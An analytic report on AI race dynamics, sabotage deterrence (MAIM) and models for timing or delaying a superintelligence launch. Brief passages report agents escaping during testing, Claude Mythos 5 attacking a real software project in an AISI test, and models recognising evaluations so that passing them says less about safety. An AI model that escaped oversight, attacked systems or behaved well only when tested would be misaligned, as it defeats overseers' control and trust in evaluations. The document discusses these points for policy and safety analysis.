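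Suppose two states share some territory equally, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 10% of the territory's value. If they fight, each can expect 45%, so both prefer to keep their 50%. Now suppose one of them will have an 80% chance of winning from next year on. It could then expect 72% from a war, so the other would have to concede that much and keep only 28%. The weakening state can still expect 45% if it fights now, so it attacks. Both would have been better off keeping the equal split, but the rising state would have had an incentive to abandon it a year later.

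Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 is 0.27, well above 0.1. What matters is that the shift is large and fast, and an AI that speeds up its own development could produce a larger and faster one than any in history.

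The same formula is also somewhat reassuring, because it implies that no shift in power justifies a war that would destroy half or more of what is at stake. A nuclear war between America and China would probably destroy more than half. Sabotage would do much less damage. If it destroyed only 1% of what was at stake, an expected shift in power of little more than one percentage point could make it worthwhile. Powell's model is about wars that one side wins outright, so applying it to sabotage is only a rough extension, but it suggests that a state falling behind in AI would try cyberattacks long before it considered bombing.

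Fearon's example from 1914 is also a reason for caution. German leaders' fear that Russia was becoming too strong made them more willing to risk a war, though he does not think the fear was enough to cause the war by itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that governments would attack over a technology that many officials still regard as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and America and China might fight over it anyway.

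Patell and Guest consider how America might credibly show that it would never use AI to threaten another country's survival. A public pledge would embarrass a president who broke it, but the embarrassment would be small compared with the gain from world domination, and voters might not mind. Stronger measures would remove the option of making such threats, for example by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the AI systems. Patell and Guest admit that full reassurance would be very difficult if everyone knew that America was about to become dominant. But a real adversary would be unsure whether America could become dominant or wanted to, so a little reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

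Fearon mentions another way to avoid war, which is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. In the old balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory sometimes let its neighbours gain some too. A country ahead in AI could share the technology or develop it more slowly. Delay can therefore reduce the risk of war by making the shift in power smaller and giving rivals time to adjust. It would increase the risk if the country behind used the delay to overtake the leader, because the former leader would then have a reason to strike.

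### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to maintain stability. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state made an obvious attempt at dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first perhaps by quietly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, by damaging the data centre. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. To keep a clash from getting out of control, states would agree in advance on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

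If MAIM worked, it would undermine the case for racing, because no state could turn a lead into dominance before the others stopped it. It would also impose a kind of delay without a treaty. The difficulty is knowing when to act, because a dangerous training run can look like ordinary business, whereas a missile launch is visible within minutes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it much harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors suppose. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined the line a project must not cross, and that a state may not believe its rival would really attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the victim may not know who sabotaged it, and that the damage may not stop the project for long.

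These are serious problems, because a state that cannot tell where the line is may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a superpower would not stand by while its rival built an insurmountable advantage. If so, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and rules that make such attacks less likely to escalate are worth having. The critics' objections are stronger against relying on sabotage to prevent superintelligence than against having such rules. Inspections like those in Plan A or Plan S would help with both problems, but a country that accepted them would already have gone a long way towards agreeing to a delay.

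### When winning does not help

The race argument also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. A misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to Americans as to anyone else, so building one first would be no victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the race as its supporters see it. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. To allow for the risk of disaster, they then lower each side's score from 2 to 1 if both race.

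That change does not remove the dilemma, since 1 is still better than nothing. They acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, and the answer depends heavily on how much worse. Suppose the rival is already racing. If America holds back, it has a 30% chance of finishing first and there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If America races too, its chance of finishing first (if there is no catastrophe) doubles to 60%, but so does the risk, to 20%. Count American victory as 1, extinction as 0 and life under the rival's dominance as L. Racing is then better when

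0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4L) > 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7L)

which holds when L is below about 0.68. If racing raised the risk of extinction to 40%, L would have to be below about 0.23. These probabilities are invented, but they show what people on the two sides have to disagree about. Somebody who thinks a world under Chinese domination would be almost worthless should race even at a high risk. Somebody who thinks most people would still have lives worth living there should accept a larger chance of losing.

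Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop the race, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which each side survives as long as both wait. The more damage a nuclear war would do, the larger the prize has to be before a first strike is worth the risk. In an AI race, if the leader loses control of its system, the country that waited suffers the full damage anyway, and if the leader keeps control, it dominates that country. Holding back therefore gives no safety by itself, though it can make everyone safer if it leads the other side to take more care or to stop.

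Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, America can take more time than the argument for keeping the lead implies, and an all-out American effort could lead China to begin one of its own.

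## Whether future generations change the answer

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. On a person-affecting view, only the deaths matter, while an impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. People who hold an impersonal view may think extinction far worse than eight billion deaths and be willing to wait much longer for a safe launch. But they also have a reason to hurry, since humanity could destroy itself in some other way while it waits.

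### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument about future people begins as an argument for speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With technology that engineers have already outlined, the energy of one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, so it could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. Each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹ a second.

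Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use his lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans living around each star. By that estimate, every second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to make existential risk as small as possible rather than put faster technology above almost everything else, as their goal might suggest. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades wastes a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of even a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

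The number of stars makes no difference to this comparison, because a smaller universe would shrink the losses from delay and from extinction by the same proportion. But the comparison depends on counting a life in the distant future as much as a life today, which utilitarians usually accept. If the future lost 1% of its value for every year people had to wait for it, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would justify a delay of only about one year.

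Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody now alive will see the settlement of space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called this a large disaster, roughly the size of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that medicine might keep some people alive long enough to see space settled and benefit from it, and that it would be unwise to put the chance of this below 1%. In that case speed matters a great deal, and people must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

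Bostrom modelled that trade-off in 2026. Häggström found the new paper very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, but the paper's reasoning is older than Häggström suggests. Häggström also fears that a misaligned superintelligence may arrive before Bostrom completes the impersonal analysis he has postponed.

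### Binder's model

The figure of ten million years leaves out the background risk that builds up during the wait. In 2021 Binder published a model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, for weighing this background risk against the transition risk of launching advanced AI. Its only objective is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both.

Let h be the yearly background risk of extinction and p the probability that a launch goes wrong. Safety work reduces p at the rate r, as in Bostrom's formula for life expectancy. A failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one ends all further danger. If humanity launches after t years, its chance of reaching safety is

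V(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate h. It raises the second at the rate rp/(1 − p), because p falls by rp a year and the chance of success is 1 − p. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

rp/(1 − p) = h

Solving for p gives p = h/(h + r), so people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to that level.

Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 0.9%, which takes 29 years. If the background risk is 1% a year, it should launch after about eight years, when the launch risk is 8.7%. Bostrom's basic formula, which counts only the life-years of people now alive, gave a wait of eight months. The table shows humanity's chance of reaching safety in each case.

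| Time of launch | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| After 8 months | 81% | 81% |
| After 8 years | 91% | 84% |
| After 29 years | 96% | 74% |

With the lower background risk, waiting 29 years instead of eight months raises the chance of a long future by 15 percentage points. Over those 29 years, about 1.8 billion people would die at today's rate, and advanced AI might have saved many of them. Somebody who counts all future generations equally would readily accept those deaths, but somebody who counts only people alive today would not, if Bostrom's basic model is right about what those people stand to gain.

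But part of the gap comes from the death rate Bostrom uses. Both formulas weigh a yearly loss from waiting against a yearly gain in safety. In Binder's formula, the loss is the chance that humanity ends that year. In Bostrom's, it is mainly the chance that an individual dies that year, which he sets at 2.5%. With the actual death rate of just under 0.8%, the best wait for people alive today is about 11 years, longer than the eight years Binder's formula gives when background risk is 1%. Counting future generations therefore calls for a longer delay only if humanity's yearly risk of extinction is well below an individual's yearly risk of death.

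The answer also depends on whether people discount the future. In Binder's model, a discount rate has the same effect as background risk, since both reduce the value of a future that people have to wait for. With a discount rate of 3% a year and a background risk of 0.1%, the balancing point rises to 23%, so humanity should launch immediately at a risk of 20%, even though future generations count. The long delays therefore depend on giving later people nearly full weight.

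Most people probably care about both their own lives and what happens after they die, as a reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper pointed out. Suppose somebody cares as much about humanity's survival as about living the 1,400 years that Bostrom expects people to get after a successful launch. With Bostrom's death rate and a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait for this person is about six and a half years. So an ordinary concern for humanity's future can lengthen the best wait from months to years.

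Another critic argues that if earlier generations had followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model, they might have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and people alive today would probably never have been born. This is a little unfair, because under the model they should have refused if the chance of success was very small. But a generation with a one-in-ten chance would have accepted, and its descendants would have had no say in the decision.

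### Two odd results

Any constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end, so in Binder's model it is always best to launch at some point, however dangerous the launch is. If safety research achieved nothing, the model's best option would be to launch at once, even at a 99% risk of extinction. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years without AI, but those years have no value in the model, which includes only the chance of reaching permanent safety. Giving them no value is hard to accept unless the future after a successful launch is worth vastly more than a thousand years of human life. Anyone who supports a permanent ban on behalf of future generations must therefore depart from the model, either by valuing those years or by expecting background risk to fall without AI.

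The model also helps explain why a government might launch transformative AI too early. A government that fears a nuclear attack may face a higher yearly risk of destruction than humanity does. If it puts its own yearly risk at 1% and humanity's is 0.1%, it will launch once the launch risk falls to 8.7%, though everyone else would do better to wait until it falls to 0.9%. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could then make things worse. If the technique reduced the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once. In the model, it would otherwise have launched about three years later, when the risk reached 8.7%, so the technique does harm only if someone would have used those years to stop the government or persuade it to wait longer.

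### How large is the background risk?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change, and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together. With natural pandemics added, the total is about 0.003% a year. At that rate, Binder's formula gives a wait of 62 years if the launch risk starts at 20%.

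Ord worries much more about technologies that do not exist yet. He estimates a risk this century of 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 from two other categories of human-made danger. Together these come to about 8%, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, they add about 0.09% a year, which brings the total close to Binder's lower figure. A background risk of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century without advanced AI. Few people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war put the risk that high, so on the impersonal view the 29-year wait fits these estimates better than the eight-year one.

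But an even spread is a rough approximation, because the danger from a new technology begins when the technology arrives. If a cheap way to make a devastating virus were 15 years away, launching a safe superintelligence in ten years might avoid that danger altogether, but launching it in 20 would be too late. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model, based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce people's total exposure to the worst dangers.

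Governments could also change the order by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach called "differential technological development." For example, they could restrict research on making viruses more dangerous and spend more on detecting outbreaks. If that worked, humanity could put off superintelligence without facing the other dangers first. Some of those dangers also grow as AI improves, since a model that can design medicines may also help someone design a pathogen. A delay that held back such models would lower the background risk, and the best wait would be longer than Binder's formula implies.

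### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on current technology. Humanity has to pass through every dangerous stage before it reaches a safe one, and faster progress shortens the time spent in each. If humanity stayed indefinitely at any stage that carries some risk, a catastrophe would be certain eventually. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Life might be less dangerous at first, but people would then have to get through nuclear standoffs and new biotechnology again.

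If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, but faster progress could bring it forward. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual positions, since somebody who just wants to survive the next thirty years may prefer slow progress, while somebody who cares about the distant future wants to reach the safe stage quickly.

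They expect a safe stage partly because richer people are willing to give up more for safety, as in Jones's models. Risk rises at first and later falls, as pollution does in some accounts of industrialisation, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner had already applied this pattern to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). In the 2024 model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, Jones's measure of how fast extra income loses its value, is above 1.

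In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation of this, the risk is 0.1% a year now and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points. In the example used for Binder's model, ten years of safety work cut the launch risk from 20% to 7%, a gain of 13 points. The inputs are illustrative in both cases, but the difference is so large that the growth argument could outweigh the case for delay only if safety research achieved very little.

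Most supporters of delay also do not want to freeze all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result applies to technological progress as a whole, and that slowing one dangerous technology while speeding up a protective one may do more good than changing the overall pace. They do not argue against regulating risky technology, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer in their model. But they assume that governments regulate well. If policy fails badly enough for long enough, slower progress could reduce total risk.

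They give an example in which it does. Safety measures improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology advances slowly enough, these measures stay ahead of it and humanity may survive, but if it advances too fast, total risk grows without limit and survival is impossible. Alignment research would fit this example if it mostly needed calendar time, as Kokotajlo suggests in saying that safety features may take time to build. It would fit less well if stronger AI did most of the research.

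A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument may fail if AGI creates a very high peak of risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, a high peak is no reason to slow down, because humanity must get past it anyway and would do so sooner with faster progress. The objection works only if waiting could lower the peak. The commenter adds that people worried about extinction mostly try to lower it by increasing the share of resources that goes to safety, which need not slow growth.

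### When the launch is the danger

The argument for growth is weaker when the danger comes from introducing a technology, as it does with transition risk. Suppose humanity will run ten experiments, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe. If speed doesn't change the risk of each experiment, running all ten in one year is as dangerous as running one a year. But faster progress raises the total risk if it makes each experiment riskier, for example by leaving researchers no time to learn from the previous one. Never running them would be safest, unless humanity needs the results to protect itself from something else.

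Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. If a government responds well, faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because the greater yearly danger gives the government a reason to be stricter.

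That second result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way, since it costs the same however many laboratories are handling viruses, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. AI safety involves both kinds of measure. A better way of detecting deception might work on many models, but testers still have to examine each new model, and they have less time for each when models arrive faster.

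Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a newer version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, takes this much further and infers that people cannot escape risk by waiting and have to outrun it. Yet it quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Their paper gives people who care about the future a good reason not to want technology to stop forever, but little reason to oppose delaying the launch of superintelligence by several years if the launch is the main danger and the extra time would make it safer.

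### If AIs inherited the future

In 2025 Matthew Barnett challenged the standard case for delay among effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They often use the "astronomical waste" argument that even a small cut in AI risk outweighs what is lost by waiting, because extinction would destroy nearly all future value. Barnett replies that a superintelligence that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, would still exist afterwards, and AIs might build a civilisation of their own across the galaxies, with enormous numbers of conscious beings who have good lives. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans to such beings just because they are human.

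Barnett agrees that it would be a disaster if everyone alive were killed. But he argues that if the future would be about as good whether or not that happened, the lives of people alive today matter most, and a delay would do them great harm. He takes a 2% risk of catastrophe and supposes that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then reduce everyone's risk of being killed by AI by one percentage point, while about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during it. This assumes that AI would otherwise have saved all of them. On his figures for deaths, a pause would have to cut the risk by a little over 0.8 points a year to be expected to save as many people alive today as it lost. A critic of his expects it to cut the risk by notably more than one point a year.

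He does not deny that a utilitarian could make a sound case for delay, but it would need a further premise, such as that AIs would not be conscious, would create less well-being than humans or would cause immense suffering. He thinks people who argue for delay seldom defend any of these, and that many of them really just want the human species to survive. He compares an AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, since in both cases everyone now alive dies and somebody else carries on.

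Critics reply that the next generation will share most of our values because it inherits our biology and culture. An AI that has killed its makers presumably turned out very different from what they wanted. Barnett answers that developers will train AIs on human writing and shape their behaviour, so the AIs' values will not be random. But the AIs that matter here are the ones whose training went badly wrong despite that human influence. One critic also thinks each generation has obligations to those before and after it, and has no right to hand its descendants' inheritance to machines.

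Nobody knows whether future AIs will be conscious, and Barnett infers that people should suspend judgement about whether the future would be better after a successful launch or under AIs that have wiped out humanity. The uncertainty supports this conclusion only if the two futures have almost the same expected value. Let v be the expected value of the future under those AIs, as a fraction of its value after a successful launch. A failed launch then destroys 1 − v of the future's value, so p becomes p(1 − v) in Binder's formula. The next table assumes a 20% launch risk, a background risk of 0.1% and safety improving by 10% a year.

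| Expected value of the AIs' future (v) | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 years |
| 50% | 22 years |
| 90% | 7 years |
| 95% | 7 months |

Someone who thinks the AIs' future is equally likely to be worthless or just as good as the alternative should set v at 50%, and would still wait for 22 years. Barnett's argument removes the impersonal case for a long delay only if v is about 95% or more. The AIs' future might be much better than ours, which would raise the average, or it might contain a great deal of suffering, which would lower it. A successful launch could also lead to a future full of conscious AIs with good lives, so the comparison is between AIs that people have made safe and AIs that have killed them. Barnett would need a positive argument to show that the second group would do nearly as well, and he admits that he has not given one.

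He also offers a thought experiment to show that people do not care much about the species as such. In one scenario, everyone lives for another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years, then dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. Most people would surely choose the first. That choice shows that they would not accept misery and an early death to preserve the species, but it does not show whether they would wait a few years longer for a cure.

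### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

The astronomical numbers depend on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives this century. David Thorstad questions this assumption in a paper outlined in *Summary*. High risk makes it more urgent to prevent a catastrophe now, but if the risk stays high, humanity will probably not last long anyway. Suppose every century carries a 20% chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect to complete four more centuries. Removing all the risk from this century would raise that number to five. The extra century is worth a lot, but it is far less than billions of years.

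The value becomes astronomical only if the danger is temporary. People who believe it is temporary often say that humanity is living through a "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that few of them have defended this claim properly, and try to do so with their Kuznets curve. Thorstad considered an earlier version by Aschenbrenner the best argument available, but objected that it made consumption the source of risk when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology, as *Summary* explains. In the 2024 model, risk rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

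Binder models a successful launch as ending the danger permanently. Without that assumption, people have less to gain from a successful launch and less to lose from a failed one. Waiting for a safer launch could still be worthwhile, but the reason would be the benefit to people alive now and the next few generations. Arguing for delay on behalf of trillions of future lives therefore requires a lot of confidence in what superintelligence could do, and somebody who thinks superintelligence is mostly hype cannot consistently make that argument.

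A more general objection is that nobody can know whether the effects of a delay over thousands of years would be good or bad on the whole. A delay would change which governments and companies introduce the technology, which wars happen and who is born, and many of these changes could matter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that a single missed consideration can turn a seemingly helpful action into a harmful one. It recommends actions that look good under many assumptions, such as safety research and keeping the peace between great powers, and does not include speeding up or slowing down AI among them.

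The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than most, because extinction is permanent. If everyone dies this century, there will be no later generations. The uncertain part of the forecast is whether delaying a launch by a few years would make it safer, a near-term question that evidence can at least partly settle. Uncertainty about everything else applies equally to launching on schedule, so it gives no reason to prefer an early launch.

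## How much safety a delay buys

Whether a measure to delay AI makes a launch safer depends on how long it postpones dangerous AI and how much the risk falls in that time. The delay can be much shorter than the measure itself. A company that stops one kind of training for six weeks may reach the same capabilities only days later than it would have otherwise.

### From weeks of pause to days of delay

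The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how long the measures of late 2026 would delay two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good as the best humans at AI research and automates it completely. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports that if Anthropic's 14-day waiting period stayed in force throughout, the first milestone would arrive about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants for the whole industry, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. All these figures are medians with large uncertainty.

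The six-week pause in pretraining achieves so little because the company's other research continues. Researchers can keep looking for better methods and improving existing models, and they can run experiments on the chips set aside for pretraining. When pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from what they have learned. In the model, only about 6% of the pause turns into delay, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

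A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Under the 14-day rule, the AI systems that help with research are always two weeks behind the best ones, which at first delays progress by about two weeks. As AI takes over more of the research and progress speeds up, a two-week-old model falls further behind the newest one, so the delay grows.

Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He calls this generous. Amodei's version would probably gain less time because it covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If AI speeds up its own development only a little, a waiting period has little effect but is also less necessary.

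### Caps on computing power

Capping the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable could gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable, and a 15% cap would cut that by about three quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does the research) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or Plan S.

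How much a cap achieves depends on how much research needs computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It assumes that better methods come from experiments, which need chips. In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does task length, and a doubling that used to take six months takes a year. The paper calls its assumption about experiments contestable, since it rules out an explosion in which AIs keep finding better algorithms without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a shortage of computing power as the best objection to that kind of explosion.

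The safety gained from a delay also depends on when the extra time comes. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a cap at a constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when haste is more dangerous and AIs are capable enough to help with alignment. Requiring companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research would shift more of the slowdown to that later stage.

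The next table shows how much each delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe at launch if that risk started at 20%. The figures for waiting periods use the later of Lifland's two milestones.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Risk if safety work cuts it by 10% a year | Risk if safety work cuts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 19.99% | 19.9% |
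| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 19.1% to 19.4% | 15.0% to 16.3% |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | 1 year | 18% | 10% |

If safety work is slow, none of these measures makes much difference. The AI Futures Project seems to expect it to be fairly fast. To illustrate what regulation might achieve, it supposes that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% with careful regulation that still keeps America ahead of China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, so the risk would have to fall by nearly half in roughly that time. But the regulation in this example would also push companies to use safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave, so extra time would account for only part of the reduction.

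### A short pause after AGI arrives

Bostrom's basic formula assumes that safety work always reduces the risk at the same rate, but in his multiphase model the rate changes. Once researchers have the real system to study, he expects a "safety windfall", because they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems.

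He assumes that safety work cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year before AGI. After AGI, the rate is 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year from then on. At those rates, the first 16 months nearly halve the risk, for example from 50% to 26%. Before AGI, the same reduction would take more than 12 years at 5% a year, or about six at 10%. If these assumptions are right, a pause of a year or so after AGI arrives would reduce the risk far more than the same pause now.

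The table shows Bostrom's best pauses after AGI becomes available, for the versions that use the 5% rates. The columns give the risk of launching AGI today, if that were possible. The model assumes a 3% discount rate, moderate risk aversion and a life twice as good after the launch.

| AGI becomes available | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
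| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | no pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the model's best pauses are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years long because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. The model is therefore not evidence that 16 months (1.3 years) is the right length for a pause, since Bostrom chose that number himself. If AGI were available now and the risk were 50%, raising the rate in the five-year phase from 5% to 10% would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 4.1. Bostrom's high death rate also shortens the pauses. With the actual death rate, and without discounting or the other adjustments, the best pause is 6.3 years at a 50% risk, but still 1.3 years at 20%.

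If people can also choose when AGI arrives, hurrying is often the best plan in Bostrom's model. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%. The best plan is to build AGI at once, if that is possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% after five more years of preparation and the same pause. In the model, getting the benefits five years sooner outweighs the extra six percentage points of risk. If today's risk is 80%, hurrying is no longer the best plan.

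In this model a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study AGI for years without danger. The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, which suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. Keeping an undeployed AGI might instead carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each month. In that case, if the launch risk starts at 20%, a 16-month pause lowers the overall chance of success from 80% to 77%, while a 3.6-month pause raises it to 83%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the longer pause is still worthwhile. Bostrom does allow for systems close to AGI making the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading biological weapons. If such systems doubled the ordinary death rate, the best pause for a 20% launch risk with AGI available now would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

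A late pause also helps only if it actually happens. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a plan to stop only dangerous models with driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. A government might also change its mind, or people might still be arguing over whether AI had reached the level agreed for a pause when it passed a more dangerous one.

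On the other hand, Bostrom warns that people may conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive slowing now would clearly do good, while others expect it to make little difference. They all support trying a moderate slowdown now, so that governments and companies know how to slow down later. Gaining that experience seems a better reason to act early than the alignment research that a few extra weeks would allow.

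### What safety tests add

In the models so far, people know how risky a launch is. Bostrom also considers an AGI whose risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test it every time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk at that moment. After each result, people revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

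At the assumed rates, the first test comes about ten weeks after AGI arrives, when safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. The estimated risk then falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. A single test is therefore informative, but it can easily miss a serious danger, because a system with a 40% risk passes more often than it fails.

Tests can make the best pause longer or shorter. In a version where AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is available now and the 10% rate applies in the five-year phase, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people can launch early after good results, and the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases people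 are better off on average with tests than with a fixed launch date, provided whoever controls the launch acts on the results.

Bostrom also assumes that the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and Rodriguez points out that good behaviour in those tests does not show whether a model is safe. If a dangerous system recognised half its tests and always passed those, passing the first test would lower the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 40% to 34%, rather than to 24%.

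### Is alignment work making progress?

Nobody can measure the rates in Bostrom's model directly, because they describe the danger of a system that does not exist yet. Evidence from existing models is hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that they attacked less often. They also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may come partly from recognising tests.

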